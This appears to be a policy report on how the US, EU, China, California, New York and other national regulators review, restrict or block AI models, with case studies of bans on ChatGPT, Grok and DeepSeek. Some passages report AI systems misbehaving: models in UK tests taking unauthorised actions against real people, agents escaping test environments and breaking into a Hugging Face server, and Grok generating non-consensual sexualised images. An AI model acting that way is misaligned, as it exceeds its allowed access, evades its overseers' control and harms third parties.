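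In October Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to work out what role the government should play, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

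The force has so far spent at least some of its time on the September accord. CNA reports that members also discussed the recent discoveries about cryptography with the companies on 3 December, and repeated the government's view that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Public accounts do not show that the force can block a model. Its membership suggests that national security officials will have more say over AI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, worries that this will favour secrecy and draw attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

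### A reviewer that depends on the companies

CAISI does much of the technical work, with very little money. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in a little over two hours. The unit dismissed one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it as well. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

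CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements under President Biden. CAISI also depends on the companies for expertise and compute. OpenAI's experts helped officials understand GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised staff and compute for joint research. Some of this is unavoidable, because the developer knows the model best. But a reviewer with few staff and little compute of its own will find it hard to check what the developer's experts tell it, and a company that resents a harsh finding can cooperate less next time.

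The unit has also stopped publishing its evaluations of advanced models, though it has continued testing. In June the White House told it to stop publishing, citing national security, as Mahasenan (2026) reports in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the source of the instruction. Neither article is an especially strong source, but the Associated Press confirms that the reports stopped and that Congress began asking why in August.

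Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Publishing the reports would make the arrangement less worrying, because outsiders could check them against the models.

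By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget, although Britain's AI industry is much smaller. It also relies on companies' cooperation and cannot stop a release, but it publishes what it finds, including its own failures. In July its tests led to 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

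CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 shortly before its general release that same month. The British institute had deliberately loosened the restrictions on the models, so its result does not show that CAISI missed something. But people can argue about the British tests and not CAISI's, because they know only how the British tests were run.

### If a company says no

Suppose a company wants to skip review and launch a closed model about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6. The executive order sets no penalty for doing so. But officials could, as Kessler hinted to Congress in July, send the company an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received.

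The company would have to weigh the delay from cooperating against the risk of an order. Cooperation delayed OpenAI's general release by 13 days, while the June order kept Fable 5 off the market for 18. Under the simplifying assumptions that cooperating removes the risk of an order and that a day of delay does as much harm to the company as a day of shutdown, the company should skip the review unless it thinks an order is more than about 72% likely. A shutdown is usually worse, though, because it cuts off existing customers and may come with threats of prosecution. If a day of shutdown does five times as much harm as a day of delay, a 15% chance of an order is enough to make cooperation the better choice.

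The review can be legally voluntary and still hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress argues that it amounts to licensing, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually favours lighter regulation, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime". But Axios' source said that OpenAI began working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot explain all of its cooperation. A company may also cooperate to get the government's help in finding faults, or to reassure its customers.

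Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned in June that the executive order's vague criteria could allow "weaponization" against companies on bad terms with the administration, according to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026). Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, got an order, while OpenAI got a request. That fits the warning, but the difference could also be because Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had not. If the criteria were published, outsiders could check whether officials had treated similar models alike.

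### Speed, secrecy and smaller developers

The administration's review process already exists, while the bills in Congress do not yet bind anyone. The administration had a framework two months after the order, and officials finished reviewing GPT-5.6 in about two weeks. Because the review is informal, officials can also change it as quickly as the models change. These advantages matter when a model can find flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use.

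There is a good argument for some secrecy. A published list of tests would show attackers what the government does not check, and a developer could train a model to do well on those tests without making it safer. But the order required only the hacking benchmark to be classified, not the whole framework. Bank regulators manage the same problem by publishing the rules and keeping their examinations of individual banks confidential. The government could likewise publish who reviews a model, how long the review takes and what happens to a company that disagrees, without revealing the test questions.

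Smaller developers have mixed interests in the review. Many will escape it because their models are not advanced enough, and makers of open-weight models can release them without a 30-day wait. That may help them catch up, but they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A start-up approaching the frontier also has to guess whether officials will consider its model "state-of-the-art", while the large companies got a briefing and could ask. If the start-up has enough money for six months, planning for a 30-day review uses up about a sixth of that time, even if the review turns out not to apply.

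### What the government could disclose

If the government published the seven-page framework with any test details blacked out, the public could see whether it contains a standard that a company can fail. Once a reviewed model was on sale, the government could also list it with the review dates and a short summary of the result. The names of trusted partners may deserve protection as confidential business information, but publishing how many partners officials rejected, and why, would reveal little about any one company.

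The best evidence that the process is voluntary would be a case in which officials asked for a delay, the company released the model anyway, and the government took no action against the company. Records of requests and refusals could reveal such a case without disclosing how the model hacks.

The Freedom of Information Act suit may make some of this public. A judge can read withheld records in private and order the release of any part that the law does not protect. That could test the government's claim that all seven pages of the framework are too dangerous to publish, but the judge would not rule on the quality of the reviews.

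## Have laws already in force restrained a release?

The European Union, China and California publish their rules for AI models, while the White House keeps its review framework secret. The EU's AI Act lets officials take a model off the market. China requires companies to pass a government assessment before they open a chatbot to the public. California mainly requires companies to disclose how they handle risks, and New York will do much the same from 1 January 2027.

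### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Each must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

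Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as for the pause in Sanders's bill. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable, and can change the threshold as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would let American officials raise their threshold but not lower it.

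A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is building such a model. It must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, and it must report serious incidents. It doesn't need permission to release the model.

Most of the leading developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only its safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the law, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more questions.

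EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to simplify the Act, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) put the deal into law in July. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

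### From a question to a recall

Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's AI Office exercises them in three steps. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are not enough, it can test the model or appoint experts to do so. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

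The European Commission has much broader testing powers than CAISI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to request the weights, the source code and the same access the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they tested. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. The White House accord has no comparable rule for its auditors.

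Article 93 only lets the Commission "request" a recall, but a developer that ignores the request can be fined. *Article 101* in the European Commission's text caps the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of a year's revenue is about 11 days of sales, and a fast-growing company's revenue from the previous year can be small compared with its current revenue. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $135 million, roughly what the company took in each day in the second quarter. A fine imposed in 2027 could be perhaps ten times as large. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no daily rate, so a company willing to pay might keep a model on sale for some time.

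Before fining a company, the Commission normally has to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In an emergency that risks serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the procedural regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens a case. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach of the Act. The regulation sets no minimum notice for such an order.

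This is the EU's closest equivalent to the American order of June, but it has two weaknesses. The Commission must find a probable breach of the Act, so danger alone is not enough. And neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions emergency orders. The Commission put that power in a procedural regulation, and a developer could argue in court that the Commission had no authority to do so. The Commission would probably reply that a power to have a model withdrawn is of little use if the withdrawal comes too late.

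### Questions, and perhaps investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

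Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor use. More than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks had to explain how they were complying. These companies had apparently done little in the year when the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Some may have had a lawful excuse, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

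In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

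The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it is placed on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the exemption ends if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. That reading fits the Act's purpose better than its wording, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and an agent that breaks into someone's server is not being supplied to anyone.

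The Act's exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which is hard to apply to an accidental internet connection. The Commission would have a stronger case over any model that was already on sale in the EU when it misbehaved, because the developer's duty to assess risks would already have applied to that model. A bad test could be evidence that the developer had assessed those risks poorly.

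Even a strong case may take years. The Commission opened proceedings against X under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. The AI Office also has a small staff for the work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent scientists can help, and it held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission.

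Political pressure may slow the Commission too. When it fined Google €890 million under a competition law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The researchers and campaigners who urged the Commission to use its new AI powers "with confidence and resolve" were probably worried about such pressure.

### Launches that skipped Europe

European users have sometimes had to wait for AI products, but the AI Act is seldom clearly the reason. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was about using people's posts as training data, a matter of privacy law. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also attributes delays to data-protection rules.

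The Commission could not enforce the Act against model developers until August 2026, so it did not order any of those earlier delays. A company might still have held a product back in anticipation of enforcement, or blamed regulation for a delay it wanted for other reasons. Better evidence that the Act had an effect would be a model that reached Europe late because the AI Office had asked for changes, with the company or the office describing what changed.

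The new powers have already made European officials less dependent on companies' goodwill. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access only because Anthropic offered it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that access would become mandatory where necessary from August. That requirement should apply to a model on sale in the EU, but a developer could argue that the Act does not cover a model it offers only to selected American partners.

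### China's approval before launch

Chinese companies need the government's approval before they open most chatbots to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply this rule to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes nearly every general chatbot.

A company first assesses its own model, then sends the results, details of its training data and a list of blocked keywords to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials test the model themselves before the national office decides. Chinese law calls this process "filing", but it works as a licensing system because the company cannot lawfully open the service until the CAC accepts the filing. It licenses the public service rather than the model.

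Political content is central to the assessment. A government standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values" such as encouraging people to overthrow the political system. Others include discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable.

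The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that the company has marked as forbidden, but no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set covers China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects in a way officials accept, because a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Products that simply use a registered model go through an easier local procedure. The CAC publishes its approvals but not its refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many applications fail or whether officials treat similar models alike. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked competitors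 what to change, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, in a process that took months.

China's approval system has clearly delayed releases. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after approval. Baidu may have spent some of those five and a half months improving a weak product, but several competitors opened their chatbots on the same day, which suggests that the regulator caused at least part of the delay. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration of China had held up an application from Apple and Alibaba to bring Apple's AI features to Chinese iPhones, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States. If that is right, officials used the approval process for a purpose unrelated to safety.

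The CAC and its local branches can also suspend a service after launch. In 2024 the branch in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, made a small AI writing site switch off its text generator for 15 days because it had produced prohibited content.

The system controls much less of what worries people about frontier models. The Interim Measures exempt research, internal use, and services offered only outside mainland China. A company can therefore train a model with dangerous skills and use it in its own laboratory without this approval. It can also publish the weights, as Chinese developers regularly do, since the rules apply to public services. The standard mentions longer-term dangers such as self-replication, but its pass marks are about content, so a model could meet all of them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

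### California and New York require disclosure

California nearly adopted a law that could have stopped a release. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used over 10²⁶ operations. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. The state attorney general could have sued to enforce these rules.

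Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, although a smaller model could be just as dangerous and a large one might do only harmless work. This was a reasonable criticism of the threshold but a weaker one of the shutdown power, because a legislature could apply that power to any model that showed dangerous abilities.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the limits on release. It took effect in January 2026 and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.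 The law also protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face breach began in a test and injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it.

The clearest change in company behaviour is in companies' documents, such as the safety framework that Anthropic wrote to satisfy the law. Once a company publishes such a framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could make this allegation because the framework was public. But the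 penalty itself is unlikely to delay a launch, since Anthropic earned about $1 million every 11 minutes in the second quarter.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version lacks that prohibition. From January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

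### The executive order against state laws

Trump tried to weaken state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Justice Department created it the following January. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Two other federal agencies were directed to consider whether their own rules could override state requirements.

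An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it, as several pending bills would. The task force can argue that a state burdens interstate commerce when it regulates a model sold across the country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A law requiring a company to publish a safety plan looks easier to defend, at least against that argument. The threat to funding may influence states more than the legal argument does, especially states that have not yet passed a law.

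### Could an authority stop a named model tomorrow?

Suppose officials learn today that a chatbot on sale in all these places gives users working instructions for a serious attack.

| | EU | China | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | No, but the developer must notify the Commission | Yes, for most public chatbots | No | No |
| Power in the AI law to stop a released model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
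| Quickest route | Emergency order based on early evidence of a breach | Order to suspend the service | Lawsuit under another law | Lawsuit under another law |
| Likely speed | Days at best, but untested | Hours or days | Days at best, if a judge agrees | Days at best, if a judge agrees |

China's regulator could act fastest because it needs no judge's approval and already knows who runs each registered service. A company can appeal, but the suspension normally stays in force during the appeal. The Commission would have to write a decision that could withstand a court challenge, and a small office doing this for the first time might take longer than the law requires. A state attorney general would have to persuade a judge using a general law on consumer protection or public nuisance.

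By 6 December the Commission had not ordered any company to withdraw a model under the AI Act. This is weak evidence about the Act's effect, because enforcement had begun only four months earlier and the AI Office prefers to settle problems in private talks. If a developer strengthened its safeguards after such a talk without telling anyone, the public record would look the same as if it had changed nothing.

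In China, the lack of a well-known ban is even less informative, because companies alter a model until it passes review or never apply for approval. The effect is visible in the country's chatbots, which avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or repeat the official line on them. California cannot ban a release under SB 53, so the law's effect would have to appear in what companies disclose and whether they keep their published promises.

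## Do blocks by national regulators change what companies do?

Since 2023, authorities in Europe, Asia and Latin America have used existing laws on privacy, pornography and cybercrime to block or restrict AI products, usually in one country and for a few weeks or months. These cases show how companies respond when they lose access to a market or to its users' data. The AI Act is too recent to provide that evidence yet.

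### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the authority's four reasons. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for using the data to train models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13. The bug had drawn the authority's attention but was not one of the reasons.

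OpenAI cut off users in Italy because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it. Its managers met the regulators by video on 5 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before ChatGPT could return. The table groups the main conditions. OpenAI's responses come from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the regulator later fined the company.

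| What the authority required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| **Before ChatGPT's return** | |
| Explain how it trains models on personal data, including data about people who don't use ChatGPT | Published an explanation and linked to it from the sign-up page |
| Let people object to the use of their data | Created online forms |
| Correct false information about a person, or delete the data if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by form or email, but said it was still researching correction |
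| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Cited its "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
| Turn away minors, based on the age they give | Turned away under-13s, but admitted older children who said a parent had agreed |
| **After ChatGPT's return** | |
| Submit a plan for verifying ages by 31 May | Submitted options on time and chose an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
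| Run an information campaign in all the main media, with content agreed in advance | Arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without the authority's agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. The Italian authority, quoted by ANSA (2023), said OpenAI had given the new information to people across Europe and, in some cases, outside it.

The changes gave people more information and a way to object, but OpenAI did not have to retrain the model or delete all the data it had been trained on. The company could keep training on people's personal data unless they objected. The authority also accepted a weaker age check than it had ordered, and a child could still lie about both age and parental consent.

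OpenAI's clearest failure came after the Italian block ended. In May the authority complained that the company had run the information campaign without consulting it, and in June it added that OpenAI's further plans for newspapers and television were unlikely to reach the intended audience. The authority had reserved the right to take further urgent action, but instead it fined OpenAI a year and a half later. OpenAI still cooperated in part, submitting its age-verification plan on time.

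### A fine that did not survive

The fine was €15 million, about 1.6% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue. The authority attributed €5.68 million of it to the failed campaign. On 18 March 2026, a judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the wrong country's regulator had made it.

Under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company normally answers to the regulator in the country where it has its main EU base for anything that affects several countries. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had opened its penalty case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before then. The judge ruled that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

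The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, because the question of competence settled the case. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mistakenly says the ruling overturned the substance of the decision. OpenAI's appeal also did not concern the 2023 block. The judge noted that national regulators can still take provisional measures in an emergency. Italy could therefore briefly block a chatbot again, but in a case like this one any lasting penalty would have to come from Ireland.

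### What the ban cost Italian users

Economists used Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment. They compared the change in programmers' output in Italy with the change in nearby countries that still had ChatGPT, and attributed the difference to the ban. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if output in Italy would have followed the same trend as output in those countries without the ban.

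The best-known result comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, who followed over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. The 50% refers only to the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a finished software release that day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. They found no significant change in broader measures of these users' activity, or among programmers who listed no organisation.

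The study also found that Italians quickly looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, about 9% more people used Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network.

The same researchers have replaced their first study with a larger one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. It found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks). Users with newer accounts did more, and their chance of contributing on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 23%.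 Beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, or the chatbot may have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, including eight before the ban and four after it, and reached a different conclusion. Productivity fell by 6.4% when Italians lost ChatGPT, and beginners' output depended on it most. The longer period makes this estimate more convincing, because programmers often need weeks to finish a piece of work and may spend the first few days of a ban looking for a way around it. But a longer period also leaves more time for something unrelated to affect Italian programmers.

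*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that during Italy's four-week chatbot ban, Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. An earlier draft, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), reported that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to AI fell by about 9% relative to the least exposed. Such a short ban is unlikely to have done that much damage by itself, so if the estimate is right, investors probably feared that more restrictions would follow.

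A comparison over a few weeks can show how much a sudden block disrupts people's work, but not the effect of a permanent ban, which would give users time to switch to another product or get better at evading the block. These studies also didn't measure what people gained in privacy. They covered the ChatGPT of 2023. AI now does much more of programmers' work, so a similar block would probably disrupt their work more today.

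### Grok in Southeast Asia

In early January 2026 users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were getting its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Three countries blocked Grok:

- Indonesia did so on 10 January, becoming the first country to act. It called the images a "serious violation of human rights and dignity", according to Nangoy (2026), in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*.
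- Malaysia followed on 11 January. Its communications regulator wanted safeguards built into Grok, and objected that X was relying mainly on users to report abuse. APSN (2026) reports that the regulator also appointed solicitors.
- The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January and imposed it the next day. Officials there treated Grok's ability to "undress" people as a cybercrime, according to RSIS (2026).

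All three governments said they would restore access once X and its sister company xAI obeyed local law and prevented such images instead of removing them afterwards. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January. xAI had promised to adapt Grok to the local market, with "total exclusion of pornographic content" (The News, *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*). Malaysia restored access on 23 January after similar promises.

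Indonesia kept Grok blocked until the start of February, when X gave it a written commitment listing specific steps. The ministry said it would keep checking those steps and could suspend Grok again. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that Indonesia had already restored access, but Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026) quotes the ministry's statement, which dates from 31 January.

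The blocks won these written promises, but they may not have caused xAI's main changes to Grok. China Daily (2026) reports that the company had restricted image generation on X for most users days before Indonesia acted. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, but Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had also opened a formal investigation two days earlier. California's attorney general opened another on the day of the announcement.

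The changes only partly worked. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain asked the Grok chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person did not consent. In mid-January it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In late January, after the new limits were announced, it did so for 29 of 43. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped posting such images, so the company had fixed the most visible part of the problem first. The tests don't show how Grok behaved in the three countries that had blocked it.

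British and EU regulators had stronger legal powers but did not use them to take Grok offline that winter. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6%. Privacy regulators in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries in February. A full investigation can establish what went wrong and lead to a large fine, but the product stays available in the meantime.

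### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot gained millions of downloads within days. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the company collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the two companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026).

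DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, but people could still reach the website. The order had no end date, and DeepSeek made no public concession comparable to OpenAI's.

South Korea's privacy regulator had more success with DeepSeek. On 15 February DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the regulator's request, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and appointed a local representative. Existing users could still use the app. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped those transfers, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users refuse to have their prompts used for training. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

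### Training on users' posts

In 2024 regulators in Ireland and Brazil intervened earlier, while companies were collecting data for future models.

Meta planned to train its AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises it for the whole EU. Meta started the training 11 months later, in May 2025, with clearer notices and an easier objection form, but it still got most of what it wanted.

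The Irish regulator went further with X, asking the High Court in August 2024 to stop the company from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X gave way within days, and in September it promised never to use the posts it had collected for training between 7 May and 1 August. The regulator ended the case, but the promise did not settle whether X could train on other posts, and in April 2025 the regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training data.

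Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta on 2 July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, a trivial fine for a company earning around $450 million a day. Meta complied but withdrew some AI features from Brazil, which put pressure on the regulator too. The authority lifted the ban on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and leave data from the accounts of people under 18 out of training.

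### The cases compared

| Case | Legal ground | Duration | Main concession | Later compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Privacy | 4 weeks | Notices, objection forms, basic age check | Age plan on time; information campaign inadequate |
| Meta, Ireland, 2024 | Privacy | 11 months | Delay, clearer notices, easier objection | Training went ahead on the revised terms |
| X, Ireland, 2024 | Privacy | Permanent for the posts covered | No training on three months of posts | No breach reported; wider inquiry opened |
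| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | Privacy | 2 months | Notices, easier objection, minors' data left out | Little public evidence |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Privacy | No end date | None announced | Website still reachable |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Privacy | 10 weeks | Transfers stopped, Korean policy, training opt-out | Little public evidence |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Pornography and human rights | About 3 weeks | Written commitment to specific steps | Ministry promised continued checks |
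| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Online safety | 12 days | Promise of more safeguards | Little public evidence |
| Grok, Philippines, 2026 | Cybercrime and child protection | 5 days | Promise to exclude pornography | Little public evidence |

A regulator can end a block early by accepting less than it first demanded, so how long a block lasted does not by itself show how hard the company resisted.

### Does a small market have less leverage?

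The cases give only limited support to the idea that a company will ignore a country that brings in little money. Italy had 1.8 million monthly ChatGPT users in March 2023, less than 2% of an estimated 100 million worldwide, yet OpenAI changed its service for all of Europe. DeepSeek conceded more to South Korea than to Italy, although South Korea has fewer people.

Italy's influence over OpenAI came partly from its EU membership. Other European regulators could apply the same law, and within two weeks of the order they had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore had good reason to settle the matter before other regulators acted. DeepSeek faced the same law in Italy but denied being subject to it, and had no European office or assets that a regulator could easily reach. A company's exposure to a country's legal system may matter more than the number of its users there.

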